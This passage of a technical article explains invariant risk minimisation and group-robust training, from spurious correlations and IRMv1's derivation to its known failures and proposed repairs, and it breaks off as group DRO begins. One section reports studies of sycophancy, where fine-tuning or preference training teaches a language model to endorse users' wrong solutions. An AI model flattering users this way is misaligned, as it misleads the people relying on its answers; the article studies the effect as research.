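# Invariant risk minimisation and group-robust training in classification and text generation

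## Spurious correlations and how models are trained

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) and group-robust training address a common failure in machine learning, in which a model learns a pattern that holds in its training data and then makes errors where the pattern doesn't hold. IRM looks for features on which the same classifier is best under all the conditions that the training data cover. Group-robust training lowers the error on the predefined group of examples with the highest error, instead of the average error. Researchers designed both for classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of categories, and have since tried to apply them to language models, which write text.

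In the standard illustration, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), a hypothetical neural network learns to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows in the training pictures stand on green pasture and most of the camels in desert. The network does well in training but fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it has learned to label green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel".

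Real photographs show much the same pattern as this thought experiment. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows the labels that a commercial image-recognition service returned for photographs of cows. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but no animal. For another cow by the water, the most specific animal label was "mammal".

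The link between grass and cows is a spurious correlation, which is a link between a feature and the desired output that holds in the training data but not reliably in use. Statisticians use the term more strictly, for any correlation that is not causal, but a correlation of that kind can still be reliable. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides and moonlight. A bright night does not move the tide, but both depend on the phase of the moon, so a model that predicts changes in the tide from the brightness of the night might do reasonably well. That correlation is harmless for someone who only wants predictions. IRM and group-robust training are likewise designed around whether a correlation will last.

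A shortcut is a spuriously correlated feature that a model has learned, or could learn, to rely on. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and could predict pneumonia fairly well from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

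### Environments and groups

Arjovsky and colleagues extend the cow example to photographs from two countries. Suppose 80% of the cows stand on pasture in one country and 90% in the other. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that camels stand on sand at the same rates, and that each country supplies 500 pictures of each animal.

| | Cows on grass | Cows on sand | Camels on sand | Camels on grass |
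|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 400 | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| Country B | 450 | 50 | 450 | 50 |
| Both | 850 | 150 | 850 | 150 |

The rows for the two countries are environments. An environment is a part of the training data collected under one set of conditions, such as a place, a period, a measuring instrument or an experimental setting. Spurious correlations differ in strength between environments. The columns are groups. A group is a predefined subset of the data, in classification usually one combination of label and spurious attribute (here, animal and background). In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) form groups this way, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups.

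The same 2,000 photographs can be divided by country or by animal and background. Dividing them by country requires a record of where each picture came from, but nobody needs to suspect that the grass is a problem. Dividing them by animal and background requires someone to name the suspect feature in advance and record its value for every picture. Within a country, the background still predicts the animal, and comparing the two countries shows that the strength of this relationship varies. Within each animal-background group, the background is constant, so it cannot help with prediction.

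Developers usually pool their data and shuffle them before splitting off a test set, which discards the record of where each example came from. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers. Shuffling makes the two sets more alike but hides which features stay the same from writer to writer.

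### Why standard training takes the shortcut

Standard training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It needs a loss, a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. For a classifier the usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. For a model $f$ and $n$ training examples, each with an input $x_i$ and a label $y_i$, ERM looks for the $f$ that minimises the average loss over all of them:

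$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Nothing in this expression mentions countries or backgrounds. A feature earns its place if using it brings the average down, and grass does.

Some made-up numbers show how large this effect can be. Suppose that the network identifies the animal correctly from its shape in 80% of pictures, whether the background is grass or sand, because some animals are small, blurred or half hidden. In the pooled data, the background indicates the right animal in 85% of pictures. The table compares three classifiers. Its last column is for a hypothetical third country where only one cow in ten stands on grass and one camel in ten on sand.

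| Classifier | Average loss | Average accuracy | Accuracy on cows on sand | Accuracy in the third country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0.50 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Background only | 0.42 | 85% | 0% | 10% |
| Both, combined for the lowest average loss | 0.32 | 85% | 0% | 10% |

ERM selects the classifier in the bottom row because that classifier has the lowest average error. When shape and background conflict, the background is correct in 17 cases out of 29, so the classifier follows the background. It therefore labels every cow on sand a camel, even when the shape correctly indicates a cow. The optimisation has worked as intended, because the average it minimises covers 1,700 pictures in which the background helps and only 300 in which it hurts.

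A model can also favour a shortcut because it is easy to learn, even when it gives no lower a loss than other features would. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network on images of stars and moons in which the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. Shape, size or position alone was enough to solve the task, and the network learned position. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, state more generally that an ERM-trained model will favour a strongly correlated spurious attribute if that attribute is relatively easy to learn.

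Developers usually test a model by measuring its average accuracy on a random held-back part of the data. This does not reveal the shortcut, because the held-back pictures have the same 85% link between animal and background as the training pictures. The shortcut scores five points higher on this test than the classifier that uses shape, but two other measures can detect it.

Worst-group accuracy is test accuracy on the group where the model does worst. For the two classifiers that follow the background it is 0%, against 80% for shape alone. The corresponding loss replaces the average over examples with a maximum over groups $g$:

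$$\max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big]$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of examples in group $g$ and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over it. The measure works on cows and camels only because somebody labelled the backgrounds. A shortcut that cuts across the chosen groups can escape it.

Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on test data whose distribution differs from that of the training data, such as the pictures from the third country. Arjovsky and colleagues state the ideal as a worst case, the largest loss in any environment $e$ from a set $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ that takes in conditions nobody has sampled:

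$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^{e}(f)$$

with $R^{e}(f)$ the expected loss in environment $e$. Nobody can compute this maximum, so in practice experimenters hold out a few whole environments and test there. Beery and colleagues did so with automatic wildlife cameras at 20 fixed locations. They trained on pictures taken on even days at ten locations, then tested both on odd-day pictures from those ten and on pictures from nine locations that the model had never seen. (The remaining location served for validation.) The species and the region stayed the same, while the background changed.

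### How a language model assigns probability to an answer

A classifier makes one choice per input, whereas a language model makes a long series of choices. It works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For any stretch of text, it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, so each step is a classification with very many categories.

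Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the answer $y$, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Take the prompt "What do cows eat?" and the answer "Cows eat grass", and count each word as one token. If the model gives "Cows" a probability of 0.5 at the start, "eat" 0.9 after "Cows", and "grass" 0.6 after "Cows eat", the answer as a whole has probability 0.27. (A real model would also have to predict a token that ends the answer.)

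Products of hundreds of such factors become minute, so training uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The next-token loss is the negative log probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next, and the loss on an answer adds these up:

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

For the answer about cows this is 0.69 + 0.11 + 0.51 = 1.31. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (Shen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) writes the loss as such a sum, while *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) also divides it by the length of the sequence. With the plain sum, a long answer counts for more than a short one. With either formula, ERM works as it does in classification. It minimises the average loss over the training texts, and a token that the model can predict from a spurious clue lowers that average just as a correctly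 labelled cow does.

A text generator faces a mismatch between training and use that a classifier does not. In training, the model predicts each token of the reference answer from the reference tokens before it, even where it would have written something else. This procedure is called teacher forcing. In use there is no reference answer, so the model predicts each token from the prompt and the tokens it has already generated. If it opens with "Yes" where the training answer opened with "No", it has to continue from "Yes", and it may have seen few examples of how to recover. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Shen and colleagues treat it as a shift in the inputs, which means that a language model's own output can lead it to unfamiliar inputs even when the prompt is ordinary.

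### Supervised fine-tuning and preference training

Developers first train a language model on large amounts of general text with the next-token loss. Because this trains the model to continue text rather than answer questions, they then train it further.

Supervised fine-tuning continues training with the same loss on example prompts and answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls it a per-token update, meaning that the model becomes more likely to produce the example's next token when the preceding text resembles its training text.

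Preference training works on whole answers. It uses judgements of which of two answers is better, or a reward learned from such judgements, and so it also supplies examples of what to avoid. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the common version in two steps. People compare two answers $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward function $r$ so that the difference in reward predicts the choice:

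$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give even odds. Developers then train the model to produce answers with high reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. In the idealised case the solution has a simple form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

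Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model's distribution over answers, $\pi$ is the new one, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward changes the distribution. If one answer's reward is higher than another's by $d$, training multiplies the odds of the first against the second by $e^{\beta d}$. Other methods, such as direct preference optimisation, the best known, train on the comparisons themselves without a separate reward function.

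### A shortcut in generated answers

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, built a language-model training dataset with a spurious correlation like the one between cows and pasture. In each dialogue, a user proposes a solution to a greatest-common-divisor problem and asks whether it is right. In one, the user proposes 32 for 192 and 160, and the assistant praises the reasoning, works through the steps, arrives at 32 and praises the user again.

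These answers are all correct because the user is always correct. Two rules fit the data equally well: agree only if the arithmetic is correct, or always agree. The second is much easier to learn, and supervised fine-tuning on such dialogues teaches the model to confirm wrong solutions too. In the cow example, the user's proposed solution corresponds to the grass, and agreement corresponds to the label "cow". The training data contains no dialogues in which the user is wrong and the assistant corrects the mistake, which is the group that would distinguish the two rules.

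Preference training can teach the same habit without such a lopsided dataset. Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied view even when it conflicts with the facts or with sound judgement. If the people who compare answers lean towards the agreeable one, the fitted reward includes a bonus for agreement itself, which the exponential in the formula above amplifies. The researchers measure how often a model endorses the user's view on prompts where that view is false. An average over all prompts would also include the many cases where the user is right and the model should agree.

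## The invariant risk minimisation objective and what theory guarantees

IRM splits a model into two parts. A representation $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction, so the whole model is $w \circ \Phi$ (first $\Phi$, then $w$). In a neural network, $\Phi$ could be everything up to the last layer and $w$ the last layer. In the definition by Arjovsky and colleagues, $\Phi$ elicits an invariant predictor if a single $w$ is optimal on top of it in every environment at once:

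$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for all } e \in \mathcal{E}$$

For squared error and negative log probability, the best prediction from a feature value depends only on the average label of the examples with that value. The condition therefore holds exactly when $\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h]$ is the same in every environment where $h$ occurs.

In the two countries of the cow example, suppose $\Phi$ keeps only the background. A picture with grass then shows a cow with probability 0.8 in country A and 0.9 in country B, so the best classifier for one country is not the best for the other. If $\Phi$ keeps only the shape, which indicates the right animal in 80% of pictures in both countries, the same classifier is best in both. A representation that gives the same output for every picture passes too, because half the pictures show cows in either country, but it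 is useless. IRM therefore also asks for a low loss:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$$

where $\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ is the set of training environments. Without the constraints this is ERM, provided the environments are equally large. With them it is a two-level problem, and a hard one. To check a single candidate $\Phi$, one would have to find the best classifier on top of it in each environment, and there are endlessly many candidates.

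### A regression example

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with three variables, where each arrow means "is generated from":

$$X_1 \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

$X_1$ is a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ is an effect of it. The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$. The noise variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other, and nothing else differs. Least-squares regression within each environment gives these weights:

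| Inputs | Weights when σ² = 10 | Weights when σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

With both inputs, the weight on $X_2$ is $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. (Arjovsky and colleagues print $\sigma$ instead of the variance, $\sigma^2$.) Apart from using no inputs, using $X_1$ alone is the only choice that gives the same weights in both environments, so it is the invariant choice.

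ERM instead relies mostly on $X_2$, because this gives a much lower error on the training data. If the environments are equally large, ERM on the pooled data puts a weight of 0.94 on $X_2$ and reaches a mean squared error of 0.94, compared with 15 for prediction from $X_1$ alone. But $X_2$ is only an effect of $Y$, so changing it does not change $Y$. If somebody sets $X_2$ to a million, one of the interventions that Arjovsky and colleagues consider, the pooled prediction is off by more than 900,000, while the prediction from $X_1$ is as good as before.

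Minimising the loss in the worse of the two environments doesn't help here, because the noisier environment always has the higher loss. The criterion therefore fits only that environment and puts a weight of 0.952 on $X_2$. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under standard regularity conditions, a solution to such a worst-case problem is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the environment losses. In this example, every such average favours $X_2$. Worst-case training gives a predictor that works only for noise levels between those in the training data, whereas the invariant predictor works at every noise level.

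The worst case over all environments is only meaningful if there is a limit on what an environment may change. Arjovsky and colleagues allow any change to how the inputs arise. They also let the noise in $Y$ vary within a finite range, but the average of $Y$ given its direct causes must stay the same. Under these conditions, a predictor is invariant across all environments exactly when it uses only the direct causes of $Y$, and exactly when it has the lowest worst-case loss.

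### From the constraint to IRMv1

The practical algorithm, IRMv1, comes out of a series of simplifications. Arjovsky and colleagues begin by replacing the hard constraint with a penalty $\mathbb{D}$ that measures how far $w$ is from optimal in environment $e$:

$$\sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda \cdot \mathbb{D}(w, \Phi, e)$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between low loss and invariance. The squared distance between $w$ and the best classifier for the environment, an obvious choice for $\mathbb{D}$, can be discontinuous at the invariant solution. In the regression example, let the representation be $(X_1, cX_2)$ with $w = (1, 0)$, so that the invariant solution is $c = 0$. When $c$ is small, least squares gives the second feature a large weight to offset the scaling. For $\sigma^2 = 10$ that weight is $0.909/c$, so at $c = 0.01$ the squared distance exceeds 8,000, although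 the representation is almost the right one. At exactly $c = 0$ the distance is zero, but gradient-based training cannot find this minimum because the distance grows as $c$ approaches zero.

The best weights for squared error solve a set of linear equations, $\mathbb{E}[\Phi^\top\Phi]\,w = \mathbb{E}[\Phi^\top Y]$. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore measure how far $w$ is from satisfying these equations instead of solving them:

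$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}(w, \Phi, e) = \big\lVert \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)^\top\Phi(X^e)]\,w - \mathbb{E}[\Phi(X^e)^\top Y^e] \big\rVert^2$$

In the example, this is $c^2\sigma^4$, or $100c^2$ in one environment and $400c^2$ in the other. Both are smooth curves with their minimum at $c = 0$.

Multiplying the features by 0.01 and the classifier's weights by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged but shrinks $\mathbb{D}_{\text{lin}}$ towards zero. The split between $\Phi$ and $w$ is arbitrary, since $\Phi$ can absorb any invertible change to $w$. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore prevent this rescaling by fixing $w$ in advance and training only $\Phi$.

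For linear models they prove that a single number is enough. A linear predictor $v$ splits into a representation and a classifier that is optimal everywhere if and only if $v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0$ in every environment. In words, making $v$ slightly longer or shorter does not lower the loss in any environment, to a first approximation. So $\Phi$ can output the final prediction itself, with a dummy classifier $w = 1.0$ that multiplies it. The penalty becomes the squared gradient of the loss with respect to that dummy:

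$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \cdot \big\lVert \nabla_{w|w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\rVert^2$$

This objective is IRMv1, and its second term, without the $\lambda$, is the invariance penalty. IRMv1 applies to any convex loss. The same $w$ multiplies every output of $\Phi$. In a classifier, these outputs are logits, the scores that a final function converts into probabilities. A $w$ above 1 makes the classifier more confident, and a $w$ below 1 makes it less confident. So the penalty is zero when a small change in overall confidence would not reduce the loss in any environment.

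Each training step uses a small random batch of examples, and squaring the gradient from one batch overstates the penalty on average. Suppose the true gradient is zero but each batch gives +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability. The square is always 0.01. Arjovsky and colleagues instead multiply the gradients from two independent batches of the same environment. That product is 0.01 or −0.01 equally often, so it averages to the correct value of zero.

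### A classification example

A classifier with two binary features illustrates how large $\lambda$ has to be. (The calculation does not come from any of the papers.) The first feature is a cue, such as a background, that agrees with the label in 80% of cases in one environment and 90% in the other. The second feature is stable and agrees with the label in 75% of cases in both environments. The environments are equally large, the labels are balanced, and the two features are independent given the label.

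A predictor that uses one feature has a single confidence $p$, the probability it gives to the label that the feature indicates. The logit is $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If the feature agrees with the label in a fraction $q$ of cases, the gradient with respect to the dummy classifier is

$$\nabla_{w|w=1.0} R^e = z\,(p - q)$$

For a classifier that uses only the cue, the best confidence on the pooled data is 0.85, which gives $z = 1.735$. This confidence is 0.05 too high in one environment and 0.05 too low in the other, so the gradients are $\pm 0.0867$. For a classifier that uses only the stable feature, a confidence of 0.75 is exactly right in both environments.

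| Predictor | Mean loss | Gradient, 80% environment | Gradient, 90% environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable feature alone | 0.562 | 0 | 0 |
| Cue alone | 0.423 | +0.0867 | −0.0867 |
| Both, combined for the lowest mean loss | 0.354 | +0.0577 | −0.0577 |

The cue has the lower loss by 0.140, and its mean penalty is $0.0867^2 = 0.0075$. The stable feature therefore has a lower IRMv1 objective than the cue once $\lambda$ exceeds about 18.6. ERM would use neither feature alone, since it can combine them. The stable feature has a lower objective than that combination only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 62.

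Even then, the minimum of IRMv1 uses both features. If a predictor uses only the stable feature, adding a small weight on the cue lowers the loss in proportion to the weight but raises the penalty only in proportion to the weight's square. So for any finite $\lambda$, giving the cue some weight lowers the objective. In this example, the cue's weight approaches zero only as $\lambda$ grows without limit.

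### The linear guarantee

The derivation explains what IRMv1 measures in the training environments. Whether invariance there carries over to new environments is a separate question, and Arjovsky and colleagues answer it for linear models. They assume that the data arise as

$$Y^e = Z_1^e \cdot \gamma + \epsilon^e, \qquad X^e = (Z_1^e, Z_2^e) \cdot S$$

Here $Z_1$ holds the stable features and $Z_2$ the others, and the matrix $S$ mixes them to form the model's inputs. The weights $\gamma$ are the same in every environment. The noise $\epsilon^e$ has mean zero and is independent of $Z_1$, but it may correlate with $Z_2$, which causes ERM to rely on $Z_2$. Some linear map must recover $Z_1$ from the inputs.

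The theorem requires more than $d - r + d/r$ sufficiently different training environments, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $r$ is the rank of the representation $\Phi$ (the number of independent directions it keeps). If $\Phi$ elicits an invariant predictor across these environments, that predictor is invariant across all environments.

The proof is by contradiction. If the predictor had the wrong weights, its optimality in each environment would require $\Phi$ to send a particular vector to zero. When the environments differ enough, these vectors together span more than $d - r$ dimensions, but a matrix of rank $r$ can only send $d - r$ dimensions to zero, so the weights must be right.

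The requirement that environments "differ enough" rules out some easy ways of making them. Two random halves of one dataset have the same distribution, so they don't serve as different environments. Splitting the data by an arbitrary variable makes the parts differ, but it can create new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance.

The theorem is more general than earlier results on invariant prediction in some respects, because it needs neither Gaussian data nor a known causal graph. But it requires many environments. With 100 inputs, a representation of rank 10 needs more than 100 environments, and one of rank 50 needs more than 52. Arjovsky and colleagues call the result pessimistic, and their simulations support that. They generated regression data with ten causes and ten effects of the target, in eight variants with and without scrambling and hidden confounders. With only three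 training environments, IRMv1 estimated the weights more accurately than ERM in every variant, usually by orders of magnitude. They tried to prove a similar theorem for nonlinear models but could not.

### How many environments, and what happens without linearity

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) point out in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that the IRM objective does not force the solution to have a high rank, so the theorem motivates the objective without ensuring that its optimum generalises. They analyse classification directly, with unlimited data from each environment. In their model, each label shifts a set of stable features by the same amount in every environment, and shifts $d_e$ spurious features by amounts that depend on the environment. The input is a function of all these features.

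When that function is linear and there are more than $d_e$ environments, any non-trivial predictor that satisfies the IRM constraint uses only stable features, barring degenerate cases. If there are instead $d_e$ environments or fewer, and their shifts are linearly independent, some predictor that uses spurious features satisfies the constraint and has a lower loss than the best predictor that uses only stable features. The optimum of the IRM problem therefore relies on spurious features.

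An example with two spurious features and two countries shows why. Suppose the label "cow" shifts the grass feature by 2 units in country A and 1 in country B, and shifts the fence feature by 1 in A and 2 in B, with equal noise throughout. Neither feature is invariant on its own, but their sum shifts by 3 in both countries, so the same classifier on the sum is optimal in both. In a third country where each feature shifts by 1, the sum would shift by only 2, and that classifier would no longer be optimal. In general, each environment adds one equation that a misleading combination of features has to satisfy, and a combination of $d_e$ spurious features can satisfy up to $d_e$ equations.

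Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor built only from spurious features can satisfy the constraint and make fewer errors than the best stable predictor in every training environment where the combined spurious signal is strong enough. They expect this to be common when spurious features far outnumber environments. Photographs from a handful of countries would surely be such a case.

Their nonlinear result is worse for IRM. They construct a representation that keeps only the stable features for inputs close to the training environments and keeps all features for inputs further away. On almost all the training data, a predictor using this representation is identical to the best stable one, and its invariance penalty is exponentially small in $d_e$. With 100 spurious features and a typical choice of the constants, fewer than four training examples in a million fall in the region where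 the two predictors differ. In a sufficiently different test environment, nearly every input falls in that region, and the constructed predictor behaves like ERM. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough, its error rate exceeds 97.5% minus a small correction.

This is an existence proof, so it doesn't show that gradient descent would find such a predictor, and a network biased towards simple functions might well not. But it does rule out a general guarantee for nonlinear models based on low loss and a low penalty in training. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training environments did cover the whole range of possible environments, ERM could be expected to do just as well. They extend all their results to several related objectives, including one that penalises differences in loss between environments.

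### Non-invariant predictors that IRMv1 accepts

Those failures come from having too few environments, or from test data too far from the training data. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found a different failure in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, where predictors satisfy IRMv1 but not the definition it is meant to approximate. Their setting has a stable feature and a cue, as in the classification example above, each with values +1 and −1. The stable feature disagrees with the label in 10% of cases. The cue disagrees with it in 20% of cases in one training environment and 25% in the other.

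Take a linear predictor $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with squared loss, and write $a$ and $b_e$ for the correlations of the stable feature and the cue with the label (here $a = 0.8$, and $b_e$ is 0.6 or 0.5). The invariance penalty is zero if, in each environment,

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2w_1w_2\,a\,b_e = w_1 a + w_2 b_e$$

Subtracting the equation for one environment from the other leaves $2w_1w_2a = w_2$. One way to satisfy this is $w_2 = 0$, which leads to the stable predictor or to the useless one that always outputs zero. The other is $w_1 = 1/(2a)$, which gives two further solutions:

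$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2a}, \qquad w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4a^2}}$$

With $a = 0.8$ the weights are 0.625 and ±0.331, so these solutions rely heavily on the cue. The solution with weight +0.331 has zero penalty because its overconfidence where the two features agree cancels its underconfidence where they conflict. A single dummy classifier can only scale both kinds of output together, and scaling them up or down doesn't reduce the loss. The predictor fails the full definition because the average label for the same output differs between the environments.

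Kamath and colleagues report these squared losses (halved, by their convention), including a test environment in which the cue disagrees with the label in 90% of cases:

| Predictor | Cue wrong in 20% | Cue wrong in 25% | Test: cue wrong in 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Stable predictor (full IRM) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Optimum under a zero IRMv1 penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
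| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The method is designed to remove the cue, but its solution relies on the cue more than ERM's does. Adding environments of the same kind doesn't help, because the false solution satisfies the equation for every value of $b_e$. The false solution also has the lower loss when the cue disagrees with the label in less than about 28% of cases.

The extra solutions appear only when the stable feature is a good predictor, with an error rate below 14.6% for squared loss or about 7.7% for log loss. They don't appear in the classification example above, where the error rate is 25%, or in Colored MNIST, the test on which Arjovsky and colleagues first demonstrated the method, because it uses the same rates.

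Kamath and colleagues also found a problem with the full definition. In one of their constructions, two predictors are invariant across all environments. One always has a loss of 0.47, while the other's loss ranges from just under 0.46 to 0.50. If the second does better in the training environments, IRM selects it, and its worst case is no better than always predicting zero. But they also prove that, under the full definition, almost any two environments identify all the invariant predictors if inputs and labels take finitely many values and the environments vary analytically (a strong form of smoothness).

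In a finite sample, sampling error gives the stable feature slightly different error rates in different environments, perhaps 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% instead of 25% throughout. Kamath and colleagues show that only the zero predictor then satisfies the exact constraint. As $\lambda$ increases, IRMv1 stays close to the ideal solution at moderate values and then collapses abruptly to zero. So $\lambda$ has to be large enough to suppress the cue but small enough to avoid this collapse, and Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose it.

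### Why classification needs more than regression

A regression model that puts any weight on a spurious feature makes errors when that feature takes an extreme value, and this reliance can be seen in its fitted weights. A classifier only has to put each example on the correct side of a boundary, so its weights are much less constrained. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) shows how this affects IRM.

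Their simplest example has a stable feature $x_1$ that is 0 or 1 and always equals the label, and a cue $x_2$ that is also 0 or 1 and usually equals it. Consider classifiers that output 1 when

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 \geq \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2)$$

Every such classifier with $w_1 > |w_2|$ makes no errors in any training environment, so it is optimal in each one and satisfies the IRM constraint when the loss is the error rate. Even infinitely many training environments would not distinguish these classifiers. But with $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0.5$, an example with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 3$ is misclassified. Only $w_2 = 0$ rules out such errors when the cue can take new values.

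Ahuja and colleagues call the stable features in this example fully informative, meaning that once these features are known, the rest of the input adds no information about the label. In the 75% example, the stable feature is only partially informative, because the cue adds information about the label. They argue that most datasets with human labels have fully informative stable features, because a person who labels a picture of a cow looks at the animal and not at the grass. The grass may well influence the label if the animal is blurred, however. Their argument puts much of ordinary image classification among the cases where IRM has no advantage over ERM.

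Arjovsky and colleagues partly anticipated this. In their paper's closing dialogue, they suggest that ERM has a good chance of succeeding when people produce the labels from the inputs. They expected invariance to matter more when the label comes from elsewhere, such as a biopsy result that a model must predict from an X-ray.

Unlike linear regression, classification also needs support overlap for the stable features to guarantee generalisation. This means that new environments contain the same range of stable feature values as the training data, though in different proportions. If the stable features leave a gap between the two classes in training, many boundaries fit through the gap, and any one of them could be the true rule. Ahuja and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee generalisation when new environments may have examples inside that gap. They also show that the invariance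 constraint alone can be insufficient even with suitable overlap.

### Proposed repairs

Ahuja and colleagues add an information bottleneck, which limits how much information the representation carries. In the two-feature example, the stable feature alone takes two equally likely values, so it carries one bit. The mixture with $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0.5$ takes four values and carries about 1.47 bits if the cue matches the label 90% of the time. Both representations classify the training data perfectly, so choosing the one with less information removes the cue. For linear classification, Ahuja and colleagues prove that combining invariance with the bottleneck works whether the stable features are fully or partially informative. The proof still assumes support overlap for the stable features.

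Other proposals tighten or loosen the test for invariance. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest replacing the single scalar with a richer family of classifiers, which could catch predictors whose errors cancel, but they leave open how to build the penalty. Kamath and colleagues consider accepting any $w$ whose loss is within a small tolerance of the best in each environment. That would address sampling error, though they describe a practical version as an open challenge. They also discuss requiring the joint distribution of labels and features to match across environments. The loss would then be the same in every environment, which would rule out choosing the wrong one of two invariant predictors. But no predictor can meet that condition if label proportions differ between environments. IRM games, a variant that recasts the two-level problem as a game between environments, have been tried on language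 models.

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the false solutions to a lack of any direct comparison between environments. IRMv1 imposes a separate condition in each one. For an output $o$ and squared loss, the condition is $\mathbb{E}_e[oy] = \mathbb{E}_e[o^2]$. Both sides can change from one environment to the next, so satisfying the condition everywhere need not make anything constant. Their alternative, MRI-v1, compares the environments directly:

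$$\mathbb{E}_{e_1}[oy] = \mathbb{E}_{e_2}[oy]$$

The false solution with weights 0.625 and 0.331 fails this test because its value of $\mathbb{E}[oy]$ is 0.698 in one training environment and 0.665 in the other. The two values can be equal only if the weight on the cue is zero. For a linear predictor the constraint is also linear, so with a convex loss training cannot get stuck in a false optimum. Huh and Baidya prove that MRI-v1 removes all spurious features from linear models without assuming Gaussian noise or binary labels, and they report near-optimal results on nonlinear image problems.

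The proof again requires more training environments than spurious dimensions. MRI-v1 also assumes that each label has the same frequency in every environment. If one country supplied mostly cows and the other mostly camels, $\mathbb{E}[oy]$ could differ between them even for a predictor that used only the animal's shape. The constraint would then rule out a predictor that IRM is meant to find.

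## Group-robust training and its variants

IRM restricts the representation that a model may use. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the standard form of group-robust training, leaves the representation free and changes only the quantity that training minimises. It is a special case of distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss under the worst distribution $Q$ in a chosen set $\mathcal{Q}$:

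$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

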